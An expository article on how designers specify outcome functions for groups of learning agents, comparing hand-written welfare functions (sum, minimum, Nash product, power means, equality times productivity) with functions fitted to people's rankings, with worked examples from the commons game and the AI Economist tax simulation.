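# Specifying collective outcomes for learning agents: hand-set value functions, crowdsourced rankings and their limits

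## What an outcome function is and where it enters learning

An outcome function is a rule that scores each collective outcome, so that a learning system can aim for higher scores. The outcome is what each member of a group is left with after a whole run of interaction, together with anything else the designer counts, such as how much of a shared resource survives. Software that learns from experience needs such a rule whenever it affects several parties at once, for example when it sets tax rates in a simulated economy or decides whose solar panels must feed less power into an overloaded grid. Someone has to decide which results for the group count as better, because the learning procedure will raise whatever number the designer gives it.

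Designers usually either write the outcome function by hand, for instance as the sum of everyone's income, or fit it to people's rankings of outcomes or behaviours. Both methods use a few ideas from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error.

### Agents, episodes and rewards

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The environment it acts in consists of the possible states, the rules, the participants and the way actions lead to outcomes. At each time step, every agent observes part of the current state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and the agents' combined actions move the environment to its next state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a reset. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. An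 agent learns by adjusting its policy to get more reward.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put agents with these parts into a small video game, the commons game. Agents walk around a map collecting apples, and each apple is a reward. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Each agent therefore gains by harvesting quickly, but if they all do, the apples soon run out. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by an action that leaves all worse off if everyone takes it.

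A lone agent on a small map learned to harvest apples at a sustainable pace. But when agents were in a group and each learned separately from its own apples, they became so efficient at collecting that, after about 900 episodes, they emptied the map well before the end of each episode. At the low point, they gathered less than half as many apples per episode as at the start of training, when they moved at random.

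Each agent's learning algorithm had worked correctly. It had changed the agent's policy in the direction of that agent's own reward, and no agent's reward included the state of the group. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) had already distinguished a "world utility", which rates the possible histories of the full system, from each learner's "private utility". In its example of a national economy, an outside observer can declare average gross domestic product over time to be the world utility, while the people in the economy pursue their personal goals and none of them needs to be maximising GDP.

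With a single agent the distinction hardly matters, since the agent's reward can also serve as the measure of success. With several agents, even an agent's own score becomes hard to interpret, because the other agents are part of its environment and they are changing too. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the usual shortcut of treating the other agents as fixed is correct while their policies stay frozen but fails when everyone learns at once. An agent can adapt well to the others' past behavior and still collect less reward once that behavior changes.

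### Two terms with other meanings

Reinforcement learning already has something with the name "value function", and it does a different job. The value function of agent $i$ is the reward the agent can expect from a given state $s$ onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r^i_t\right]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is the agent's reward $t$ steps from now, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the expectation assumes that all agents follow some given policies. If an agent is certain to collect one apple at each of three steps, starting now, and nothing afterwards, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the value is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. This value is a forecast of one agent's own discounted reward and does not measure whether the group did well. In a hand-set value function for a group, "value" has its everyday meaning of what somebody holds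 to be good.

The term "outcome function" avoids that clash, but it already has another meaning in mechanism design, the part of economics that devises rules under which self-interested participants bring about a desired result. There, the outcome function maps what the participants do or report to what happens. The lecture notes *mechanism design and the revelation principle* give the example of an auction, where the function takes bids and returns an allocation with a payment rule. Suppose three people bid 10, 7 and 4 for a painting, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The mechanism designer's outcome function then returns "the first bidder gets the painting and pays 7". Only the scoring kind of outcome function rates how good that result is. The economist Eric Maskin distinguished outcomes, goals and mechanisms in his Nobel lecture of December 2007. Under that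 division, a scoring function belongs with the goals and an auction rule with the mechanisms.

The same idea appears in the engineering literature as a "social cost function", with the sign reversed so that lower is better.

### Four outcomes for three agents

Suppose three agents share an environment and an episode can end in one of four ways. The numbers are payoffs, such as apples collected.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
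|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 4 |

It is worth deciding which of the four is best, and why, before using any formula.

Unanimous preference cannot rule out any outcome in the table, because moving from any one to any other leaves at least one agent with less. Agent 1 does best under C, agent 2 under A and agent 3 under B, while D is no agent's best or worst outcome. To choose a single winner, someone has to decide how much one agent's gain counts against another's loss, and economists have long accepted that no formula for doing so is neutral. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a study of how to search for governance rules for groups of agents, repeats the classic statement that any specific form of a welfare function (an outcome function that depends only on how well each individual fares) requires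 "value judgments".

### Three places where the function can enter

The designer can bring in a score for the four outcomes at three different points, and the consequences differ.

In its mildest use, an outcome function only scores the group's behavior, while the agents learn from their own rewards. Perolat and colleagues did this with four "social outcome metrics". Efficiency adds up what all the agents collected, equality reflects how evenly they shared it, and sustainability reflects how late in the episode, on average, they collected it. Agents in the commons game can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for 25 steps, and the fourth metric, peace, tracks how much of the time agents spend free of such time-outs.

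From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually slightly exceeded their level before the collapse, while peace fell steadily. The agents had learned to knock one another out, which left fewer harvesters on the map at any moment and gave the apples time to regrow. The four metrics do not determine whether the group ended up better off than the peaceful beginners. Each metric alone is an outcome function, but the set is not, because it cannot rank two results when one has more apples and the other has fewer time-outs. Perolat and colleagues accepted this, arguing that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives.

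That practice has lasted, and the list of metrics has grown with the games. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) added a count of the waste cells that agents clean up for the common good. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) applied the approach to societies of language-model agents that share a resource, and measured, among other things, how long the resource lasts. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) added a score for how evenly agents divide the labour. The score drops to zero when one agent does all the work and the rest live off it, which a table of harvests alone could miss. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that choosing a metric is much easier in a team game, where all agents receive the same reward and that reward is the only candidate.

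Team games are also the clearest example of the second use, in which the outcome function becomes the agents' own reward, so every agent receives the group's score instead of its private harvest. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, list urban traffic control, air traffic control and the scheduling of electricity generators as areas where researchers use this setup. In the table, training on private payoffs pushes agent 3's policy towards B, while training on a shared score pushes it towards whichever row the designer's function ranks highest, even if that row is C and leaves agent 3 with a single apple.

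A shared reward removes the conflict between agents, but when hundreds of agents receive one common score, a single agent's action barely changes it, so the agent has little to learn from. Wolpert and Tumer therefore ask which private rewards will produce a high world utility when each agent pursues its own, rather than giving every agent the world utility itself. A designer who builds all the agents can choose these rewards freely, but a regulator cannot, because people already have goals of their own.

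The third use is for that situation. The function is the objective of a planner, a learning system that sets rules, taxes or allocations for other agents. *Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a game with a leader and followers. The planner first sets the rules. The agents then learn to do as well as they can for themselves under those rules, and the planner receives the score of the outcome. The paper's example is another apple-picking game, in which the planner sets a tax rate for each of three income brackets, collects the tax every 50 steps and shares it out equally. With a flat rate of 50 per cent and harvests of 12, 6 and 0 apples, the tax brings in 6 + 3 + 0 = 9 apples, each agent gets 3 back, and they finish with 9, 6 and 3.

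That sum assumes that the harvests stay the same, and they need not. An agent that keeps only part of each extra apple may learn to pick fewer, which in a commons could be a loss or exactly what the orchard needs. The planner therefore controls the outcome only through the agents' response to the rules. (Zhang and colleagues published the game as a proposal, without experimental results.)

The planner in this arrangement may not work for the group. Zhang and colleagues allow that its objective may be entirely selfish, such as revenue. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) defines the planner's objective separately from the group's welfare. A principal, such as an insurer, pays a learning agent, its client, to influence the client's actions, and each has its own reward. Social welfare is the sum of the two rewards, and the payments cancel out because one side receives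 what the other pays.

A planner can also choose a reasonable objective that is still the wrong one. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) analyses institutions that reward cooperators or punish defectors in two standard social dilemmas. Earlier work had mostly looked for incentives that produce a lot of cooperation at low cost. This paper instead scores incentives by the population's total payoff minus the institution's spending, and finds a systematic gap between the incentives that do best on cost or cooperation and those that do best on welfare. Increasing cooperation and making people better off can therefore require different rules. The result is mathematical and assumes simple, well-mixed populations, so the size of any gap in a real institution is unknown.

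An error in the outcome function therefore matters more when the function is a training objective than when it only evaluates a finished run. Researchers can correct a misleading evaluation by applying a better function to the same data, but an error in the objective changes the behaviour itself, because training moves the agents or the rules towards whatever the function overrates.

### Contested values and values that are hard to state

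Choosing the function is hard for two different reasons. The first is that people sometimes disagree about what is good. In an example from Rădulescu and colleagues, a group of friends leaves the choice of a shared holiday to software agents, one per friend. The friends agree that cost, distance to the beach, hours of sun and nearby museums matter. They still rank the options differently because one cares more about museums and another about the beach, and better data on hotels will not resolve that disagreement.

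Engineers face the same problem with higher stakes. In *Welfarist Control Design*, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider households that feed solar power into a grid that cannot take it all. One rule cuts output so that the least energy is wasted overall. Another keeps the largest cut to any household as small as possible. A third weighs each cut against what the household is still allowed to generate, and never shuts anyone off completely. There are serious arguments for all three: renewable-energy targets, equal access to a public grid, and the worry that uneven losses will discourage people from investing in panels. Hall and colleagues judge that, in practice, the choice mostly follows industry norms and conventions. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) observe that even the earlier question of how far one person's cost can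 be compared with another's may be a political decision.

In other cases the function is missing even though nobody disagrees. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a patient with a serious illness who wants the best chance of a cure and the fewest side effects. A function needs an exact trade-off between the two for every combination that might come up, and hardly anyone can supply that in advance. People can often still say which of two concrete treatments they prefer, so a designer may ask them to score or rank possible outcomes and model the function from their replies.

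A rough way to tell the two cases apart is to show several people the same pair of outcomes, say A and D from the table. If they understand the numbers and firmly choose differently, the value is contested. If they choose alike on this pair and many others, but no one can write a formula that reproduces their choices, the value is shared but hard to state. Rankings are a natural remedy for the second problem, but they only record the disagreement in the first, and someone must still decide what to do about it.

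Real cases tend to mix the two, partly because people can agree on a word but mean different things by it. Hall and colleagues use the example of "equality" and ask what is supposed to be equal. People may mean equal resources, costs, expectations beforehand or results afterwards. Someone who picks B from the table because it is equal might reject it after learning that agent 1 did nearly all the work. The payoffs haven't changed, so a function that takes only payoffs as input would have to give B the same score in both cases.

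## Writing the function by hand: what to measure, on what scale, and how to combine it

A designer who writes an outcome function by hand has to decide what counts as good for one agent, which comparisons between agents to trust, and how to combine several numbers into one. The formula comes last and can use only the measures and comparisons already chosen.

### What counts as one agent's good

The payoffs in the table of four outcomes were apples. Apples are easy to count, but a count leaves out the effort of picking them and treats the hundredth apple like the first. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tried to include both. In their simulated economy, agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins, while a planner sets the income tax. An agent's utility, the number that stands for how well off it is, depends on its coins $C_i$ and its accumulated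 labour $L_i$:

$$u_i = \frac{C_i^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - L_i, \qquad \eta = 0.23$$

The first term grows more slowly as an agent gains coins, so one more coin is worth about half as much to an agent with 18 coins as to an agent with one. Building a house takes 2.1 units of labour and pays between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the agent's skill. For an unskilled agent that already has 1,000 coins, the 10 coins from another house add about 2.04 to the first term. This is less than the labour subtracted, so the agent ends up slightly worse off, although a designer who counted only coins would record a gain of 10.

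The designer also has to choose whether to measure how well off people are or how much they gain. Hall and colleagues give the example of a bus operator with six buses in the city, three in the suburb and four spares. Each bus takes an hour to complete its loop, so before the spares go out, people wait five minutes on average in the city and ten in the suburb. The operator measures the total waiting time that the spare buses save in each zone. With this measure, a rule that protects the worse-off zone protects the zone that gains less from the spares, which may not be the zone where people wait longer.

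The designer also has to choose the period over which to total each agent's effort. Suppose two agents must do a chore twice, and the designer wants to keep the largest individual effort low. Each time, one agent can do the chore alone with 10 units of effort, or both can split it with 8 units each. Splitting is better if each round is scored separately, but taking turns is better over both rounds, because each agent's total is 10 instead of 16. If they toss a coin each time to decide who does the chore, each agent's expected total is also 10, but half the time one of them does it twice and spends 20. So it also matters whether the function scores expected or actual effort.

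A rule for combining costs can distribute them differently in a running system than in the controller's plans. Hall and colleagues simulated households with batteries on a small power grid, under a controller that makes a new plan at every step. When they reduced the capacity of one line, the plans made under the rule that minimises the largest cost spread the burden across all households. But in the actual run, the household with the biggest load behind that line did worse than it would have under a rule that minimised total cost.

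### Which comparisons between agents to trust

Suppose the designer has settled on a payoff $u_i$ for each agent. The standard candidates for combining the payoffs are the sum, the minimum and the product:

$$W_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i u_i \qquad W_{\min} = \min_i u_i \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_i u_i$$

Economists call the first utilitarian and the second maximin, which they associate with the philosopher John Rawls. The third is the Nash product, from John Nash's theory of bargaining. Of the four outcomes, A (8, 8, 2), B (5, 5, 5), C (18, 4, 1) and D (7, 6, 4), each rule ranks a different one first. The last three rows of this table repeat the calculation with agent 3's payoffs multiplied by five.

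| Function | A | B | C | D | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 15 | 23 | 17 | C |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | B |
| Product | 128 | 125 | 72 | 168 | D |
| Sum, agent 3 × 5 | 26 | 35 | 27 | 33 | B |
| Minimum, agent 3 × 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6 | A |
| Product, agent 3 × 5 | 640 | 625 | 360 | 840 | D |

Multiplying by five only changes the unit, as if someone had recorded agent 3's harvest in fifths of an apple. Agent 3 is no better or worse off, yet the sum is now highest for B and the minimum is highest for A. The product is still highest for D, because every row's product has grown by the same factor.

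A careful designer would notice the mistake with apples, but it may be undetectable with utilities, because they have no common unit unless the designer supplies one. Hall and colleagues' test is to decide which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning, and to allow only functions whose ranking stays the same under those changes.

The sum passes if a unit of payoff means the same for every agent. The agents' scales can have different zero points, because adding a constant to one agent's payoffs changes the total for every outcome by the same amount. Hall and colleagues think a shared unit is plausible for a fleet of identical rooftop solar systems on the same tariff, where a lost kilowatt-hour costs every household the same.

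Applying the minimum requires knowing only who is worse off, not by how much. Replacing every payoff in the original table with its logarithm therefore leaves B ranked first under the minimum, but the sum then selects D instead of C, because a sum of logarithms ranks outcomes as the product does. Other rules also need only this information, such as maximising the middle payoff, which would select A. Hall and colleagues rule those out by adding an equity requirement. A transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one must not make the outcome worse, as long as it leaves their order unchanged and affects nobody else. Maximising the middle payoff violates this requirement, because if agent 2 gives one apple to agent 3 in outcome A, the payoffs become 8, 7 and 3, and the middle one drops from 8 to 7.

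The product needs no comparison between agents at all. Each agent needs only a benchmark, an outcome bad enough that everyone gains from any alternative, and the designer multiplies the gains:

$$W_{\text{Nash}}(x) = \prod_i \big(u_i(x) - u_i(x^\circ)\big)$$

Here $x^\circ$ is the benchmark, which was zero apples for everyone in the table. For solar panels it can be a complete shutdown, and for many engineered systems it can be a fallback mode. The drawback is that the ranking now depends on the benchmark, so changing the benchmark can change the winner.

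Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, classify the product differently, accepting it only when utilities have a true zero and a common unit, so that it makes sense to call Bob twice as satisfied as Alice. When agents' scales cannot be compared, they find that no function is acceptable. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that the only way to combine separate rankings while meeting a few mild conditions is to make one person a dictator. The two papers are compatible because Hall and colleagues let the ranking of two outcomes depend on a third, the benchmark, while Berdoz and Wattenhofer do not.

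That dependence is easy to underrate. An obvious way to fix the unit problem is to divide each agent's payoffs by their range across the available outcomes, then add the results. In the original table the ranges are 13, 4 and 4, and A wins with 3.12 against 3.04 for D. If B becomes unavailable, agent 1's range shrinks to 11 and agent 3's to 3, and D beats A by 3.47 to 3.39, so removing a losing option has changed the winner. Anyone who controls the list of options could exploit this. With a fixed benchmark, the result at least depends on a single choice that people can see and argue about.

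The test also bears on how good the measurements have to be. A grid operator can observe how much power a household exports but not what that power is worth to the household. Hall and colleagues show that if the benchmark is zero export and every household is exporting something, the product of the households' exports ranks outcomes correctly. The unknown worth of a unit to each household multiplies the product by the same number for every outcome, so it doesn't change the ranking. To rank outcomes by a sum, the operator would need to know what a unit is worth to each household.

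The functions therefore divide a scarce resource differently. In another simulation by Hall and colleagues, a server divides its transmitting power among three video streams with changing reception. Maximising the sum of frame rates gives the power to the streams that use it best and leaves little for the rest. Maximising the product gives every stream equal power as long as none is at full quality. Maximising the minimum moves the frame rates towards equality, however much power a viewer with poor reception needs.

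### Between the sum and the minimum

The three functions belong to one family, the power means. For positive payoffs and $n$ agents,

$$M_p(u) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the $n$-th root of the product, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Lowering $p$ gives more weight to those who have least. Economists often write this family in isoelastic form, as a sum of terms $(u_i^{1-\eta}-1)/(1-\eta)$, which gives the same ranking when $p = 1 - \eta$. Zheng and colleagues apply the same curve to coins to describe how an agent values money, whereas I use it here to describe how much the designer cares about inequality.

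Of the four outcomes, C has the highest power mean when $p$ is above about 0.43, D when $p$ is between about −3.4 and 0.43, and B when $p$ is lower. A never has the highest mean. D ranks first under quite different degrees of concern for the worst-off, which is reassuring for a designer who cannot say exactly how much concern is right.

Most members of the family require more information than the three familiar ones. According to Berdoz and Wattenhofer, an arbitrary $p$ requires payoffs with a common unit and a true zero. Changing one agent's unit can change the ranking for any $p$ except $p = 0$.

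There are other ways to compromise. If both levels and differences are comparable, the designer may take the average and subtract a penalty for inequality. One such function mixes the average with the minimum, giving the minimum a share $\gamma$:

$$W_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,\bar{u} + \gamma \min_i u_i$$

Of the four outcomes, C scores highest when $\gamma$ is below 0.4 and B when it is above. At exactly 0.4, B, C and D all score 5. D, the compromise that does best under power means over a wide range, never scores highest alone. So a designer who says only that efficiency and equality should be balanced has not yet specified a function, and two reasonable ways of balancing them can lead to different choices.

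### What "equality times productivity" rewards

Zheng and colleagues gave their planner two alternative objectives. They call the first utilitarian, but it is a weighted sum in which each agent's utility counts in inverse proportion to its income. If utility were simply income, the weights would cancel the incomes and leave the harmonic mean, the power mean with $p = -1$. That function selects D, while the plain sum selects C. (Their actual utility also includes labour and the flattening curve, so the match is only approximate.)

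The second objective multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that adds up the gaps between all pairs of agents:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_i x_i} \qquad \text{equality} = 1 - \frac{n}{n-1}\,G$$

The factor $n/(n-1)$ normalises the index, so that equality is 0 when one agent has everything. Both numbers use coins and ignore labour.

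The product sounds like a balance of two goals, but it simplifies. Take three agents and order their payoffs $x_1 \le x_2 \le x_3$, with total $S$. The three gaps between them add up to $2(x_3 - x_1)$. The double sum counts each gap twice, so it is $4(x_3 - x_1)$, and with $n = 3$ the index is

$$G = \frac{4(x_3-x_1)}{6S} = \frac{2(x_3-x_1)}{3S}$$

Multiplying by $3/2$, subtracting from 1 and multiplying by $S$ gives

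$$\text{equality} \times \text{productivity} = S - (x_3 - x_1) = 2x_1 + x_2$$

The score is twice the poorest agent's payoff plus the middle one. Outcome A scores 12, B 15, C 6 and D 14, so B ranks highest. The richest agent's payoff doesn't affect the score. If agent 1 in outcome D harvested 70 apples instead of 7, total production would rise from 17 to 80 and the score would stay at 14.

The same thing happens with any number of agents. The $k$-th poorest of $n$ gets the weight $2(n-k)/(n-1)$, which is zero for the richest. With two agents, the function is twice the smaller payoff. With four, as in the smaller version of the simulated economy, the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0.

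A planner with this objective still has a reason to care what the richest agent earns, because it can tax those earnings. Suppose the richest of four agents earns 10 more coins, pays half in tax, and the planner shares the revenue equally. Each agent receives 1.25 coins. The three poorer agents' shares add $1.25 \times (2 + 4/3 + 2/3) = 5$ to the score, exactly the amount of the tax. As long as that agent stays the richest and nobody else changes their behavior, its extra income is worth to the planner what it pays in tax and nothing more. (How the agents respond when a planner trains on this objective is a separate matter.)

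The normalising factor makes a difference. Perolat and colleagues define equality in the commons game without it, as $1 - G$. With twelve agents, their measure bottoms out at 1/12 even if one agent takes every apple. They do not multiply it by anything, but a designer could easily borrow the formula and do so. For three agents the result would be

$$S - \tfrac{2}{3}(x_3 - x_1) = \tfrac{5}{3}x_1 + x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}x_3$$

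Now the richest agent's gain counts a little, and B and D tie at 15. Two papers can both report "equality" but rank B and D differently.

Using an equality index alone would be worse. Hall and colleagues compare a case where two agents bear costs of 1 and 2 with one where both bear 3. The Gini index rates the second as better, although both agents are worse off. Multiplying equality by productivity avoids this because no agent's weight is ever negative. In the normalised version, though, any larger penalty on inequality would make the richest agent's gain count as a loss to the group.

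### Inferring the function from past decisions

A designer may have no formula in mind but know of a decision maker whose judgement people trust. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, ask whether a learner can recover the function behind such decisions. They assume the function is a power mean, possibly with a different weight for each person, and that the learner is given everyone's utilities for every option. The data are either the decision maker's scores for options or, more realistically, choices between pairs of options.

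A person's choices among the four outcomes put bounds on their $p$. Someone who weighs the agents equally and chooses D over C must have a $p$ below about 0.43. If they also choose D over B, their $p$ is above about −3.4. Further choices can narrow the range, but the learner gains little from a choice between two outcomes that most values of $p$ rank in the same order.

Pardeshi and colleagues prove that this takes a manageable amount of data. When the weights are known, the number of pairwise choices needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of people, so doubling the population adds a roughly constant number of choices. When the weights are unknown, the number needed grows slightly faster than the population. If a share $\rho$ of the choices is wrong at random, the number needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\rho)^2$, so it is four times as large when a quarter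 of the choices are wrong.

Pardeshi and colleagues tested the method on utilities modelled on 18 real donors, volunteers, recipients and staff connected with a food charity. The options were hundreds of organisations that could receive a donation, and the utility models used features such as travel time, local poverty and how recently an organisation had last received food. The researchers simulated the decision maker, however, by generating noisy judgements from a fixed $p$ and set of weights, then checked whether their algorithm could recover both. Its estimates of the weights were more accurate with more data and less noise. Its estimates of $p$ varied more in the pairwise test, which used $p = -1.62$, than in the test with scores. They suggest that changing a negative $p$ makes less difference to the choices, so the judgements provide less information about its value.

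The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a power mean when there is one. Whether real officials choose by anything like a power mean remains open, and the method has trouble detecting when they don't. Suppose an official picks A from the four outcomes. No power mean with equal weights ranks A first, but one that gives agent 2 nearly all the weight does, because agent 2 does best under A. A learner with free weights would therefore represent the official as favoring agent 2, when the official might have been keeping a promise. Pardeshi and colleagues mention using a learned function to imitate a good decision maker in other domains, and acknowledge that a wrong model would raise ethical problems there. In this example, the imitation would reproduce favoritism in the new domain instead of promise-keeping.

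### From objectives to variables to weights

A designer needs to decide what to measure before fitting any weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a procedure for people who are not specialists in reinforcement learning, using driving as its example.

The designer begins by listing objectives and asking why each one matters. Avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, avoiding tolls because it saves money, and driving smoothly because it keeps passengers comfortable. The designer repeats the question until the answers are fundamental, then finds measurable stand-ins for them, such as trip duration in seconds, cost in dollars and passengers' satisfaction ratings. The choice of stand-in can introduce errors. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk, which would give a bad score to a driver who brakes hard to avoid a child.

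The list will probably be too long, and some variables will duplicate others. The designer therefore draws a diagram of which variables cause which, and estimates what each would cost to measure. A variable counts as covered if the designer measures it, or if all its direct causes are covered. Finding the lowest-cost set of measurements that covers everything important is a standard problem in network theory, and an algorithm can solve it exactly. But covering a variable through its causes may not be enough, because the final function is a weighted sum. Speed and following distance may together determine the risk of a crash, but a weighted sum of the two need not track that risk.

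The last step is to fit the weights by asking someone which of two hypothetical trips they prefer. With only time and money, each question tests a price for a minute saved. Suppose that price is between zero and one dollar. If the person would pay $10 to save 20 minutes, a minute is worth at least 50 cents to them, and the next question can test 75 cents. Seven such answers narrow the value to within a cent. With more variables, each answer rules out part of the region of possible weights, and the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of variables.

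Shi and Knox stress that the answers can never contradict one another, because every question divides the weights that are still possible and either answer leaves some of them. This saves effort, but it also means that contradictions can't reveal a mistaken answer. If the person answers one question carelessly, the procedure will still find precise weights, but in the wrong region. The same would happen if two people with different values took turns answering. The procedure assumes a single correct set of weights, and the paper reports no experiments with real people.

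Restricting the function to a weighted sum also matters for group outcomes. If the variables are the three agents' payoffs, equal weights always favor C. B wins only if the weights favor agent 3, which is not the same as valuing equality. A designer who wants the function to favor equality must include a variable for it, such as the smallest payoff.

### Should anything besides welfare count?

The sum, the minimum, the product and their relatives depend only on how well each agent fares. Welfarism is the view that nothing else should matter, and Hall and colleagues defend it with a theorem about rules for ranking three or more outcomes. The rule must work for any payoffs the agents might have. It must rank one outcome above another if every agent is strictly better off under it. Its ranking of two outcomes may depend only on the payoffs in those two, and tiny changes in payoffs must not cause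 jumps. Any rule that meets these conditions ranks outcomes by some function of the payoffs alone.

For example, two episodes of the commons game might both end with 5 apples for each agent, but in only one of them did the agents use their beams to knock each other out. Suppose a designer ranks the peaceful episode higher. If that preference is more than a tie-breaker, the peaceful episode should still rank higher when each agent ends with slightly less, say 4.99 apples. The designer would then be choosing an outcome in which every agent has less.

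Berdoz and Wattenhofer give a further argument for using a welfare function in automated planners: it also excludes the planner's own opinions. In their framework, anything excluded can at most break ties between outcomes with equal welfare, so a planner with strange views could not impose them at people's expense.

The economist Amartya Sen, who did much of the work on comparability that this approach uses, was also one of welfarism's best-known critics. He objected that a welfare function gives equal payoffs the same score even when they come from very different histories. Agent 3 may end up with 2 apples in outcome A because it preferred to rest, because it arrived late, or because the others kept firing at it. Someone who thinks that people have rights, that those who work more deserve more, or that a fair procedure matters in itself will want to score these cases differently.

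Sen also showed in 1970 that even the first of the three conditions can clash with a modest right. Suppose there is one copy of a scandalous novel. A prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbor enjoy it. The neighbor most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it herself than leave it unread. If people may decide for themselves what they read, "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it", and "the neighbor reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both prefer the prude reading it to the neighbor reading it. These rankings form a cycle, so no outcome is best.

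Welfarists can meet part of the objection. Hall and colleagues allow unequal weights for entitlements, priority or investment. If two partners invested in the ratio 3 to 1, maximizing a product with exponents in that ratio splits a profit of 100 into 75 and 25, which fits one simple notion of desert. Designers can also protect some rights outside the function by removing options, such as the beam in the game. Hall and colleagues also acknowledge that people's willingness to accept an allocation depends on how it came about as well as on who gets what.

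The more ambitious reply is that being shot at already lowers people's welfare if they mind it, so a complete measure would give the two episodes different payoffs. That may work in theory, where utility can include anything a person cares about. But a designer has to work with apples, coins or exported power, which don't measure how the agents were treated. With these measures, it is much harder to defend refusing to give up a hundredth of an apple for a peaceful episode, because apples are only a proxy for how well the agents fared.

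## Training toward a hand-set function: tax policy and shared resources

While a planner trains on an outcome function, the agents are learning too, so a rule's current effect poorly predicts its effect after they adapt.

### How a planner and its agents learn together

Suppose that, without taxes, half of a large population earns 2 coins each and the other half earns 18. A planner sets one flat tax rate $\tau$ and shares the revenue equally, and its outcome function is the number of coins the poorest agents end up with. If incomes never changed, the best rate would be 100 per cent, which would leave everyone with 10 coins. But an agent that keeps nothing has no reason to work. Say that agents cut their earnings in proportion to the tax, to $2(1-\tau)$ and $18(1-\tau)$. A poor agent then ends up with

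$$(1-\tau)\cdot 2(1-\tau) + \tau\cdot 10(1-\tau) = (1-\tau)(2+8\tau)$$

The poor agent has the most coins, 3.125, at a tax rate of 37.5 per cent, compared with 2 coins under no tax and none under a full tax.

A planner that learns by trial and error doesn't have this formula. If it raises the rate faster than the agents adjust, the score goes up at first and then collapses as they stop working. Once they have stopped, there is no income to tax, so cutting the rate to 90 per cent has no visible effect. The planner learns nothing until some agents try working again.

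In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues let both levels learn in the same simulation. The planner sets tax rates at the start of each tax year, the agents act for 100 steps, and the planner then collects the tax and shares it out equally. An episode lasts ten tax years. Between episodes, the learning algorithm shifts each agent's policy towards actions that brought it more utility, and the planner's policy towards rates that led to a higher score. Each reward is the change since the previous step:

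$$r_{i,t} = u_{i,t} - u_{i,t-1} \qquad r_{p,t} = W_t - W_{t-1}$$

Here $u_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s utility at step $t$ and $W_t$ is the outcome function's score. The changes in score add up over an episode, so apart from discounting, the planner's total reward is the final score minus the starting score.

Without staged training, this setup tends to fail early, because untrained agents are penalised for labour and taxed before they have learned to earn much, so they learn to do nothing. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the labour penalty gradually, then taxes, and at first rewarded the planner for choosing its rates almost at random. The agents learned to cope with many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise them. The planner's score fell while the random taxes were being phased in, and started to rise at around 30 million steps, when the researchers had reduced the reward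 for randomness far enough. When they reduced it too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because the agents were still so unskilled that their behaviour distorted its score.

### The AI Economist against three other tax systems

Before using the method on a complicated economy, Zheng and colleagues tried it on one with a known answer. A hundred agents each choose once how many hours to work, and no agent's choice affects another's. The economist Emmanuel Saez had already derived a formula for the best tax rates in this case. The formula balances the money that a higher rate redistributes against the income that people stop earning because of it. That lost income depends on the elasticity of income, or how strongly incomes respond to tax rates. The trained planner arrived at nearly the same rates and the same welfare as the formula.

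The larger economy is the house-building one described earlier, called Gather-Trade-Build. The planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, which is the share it takes of every coin earned within that bracket. Rates are set in steps of five percentage points, so there are about 1.8 billion possible schedules. The planner can see what agents own, trade and earn, but not how skilled they are at building.

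The most skilled builders learned to buy materials and build houses, while the other agents mostly learned to gather materials and sell them. As a result, a tax on one agent could lower another's income. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials, and the price of materials fell. The two least skilled agents then earned less, although their incomes never came near that bracket. The Saez formula does not account for this effect because it assumes that agents respond to taxes independently.

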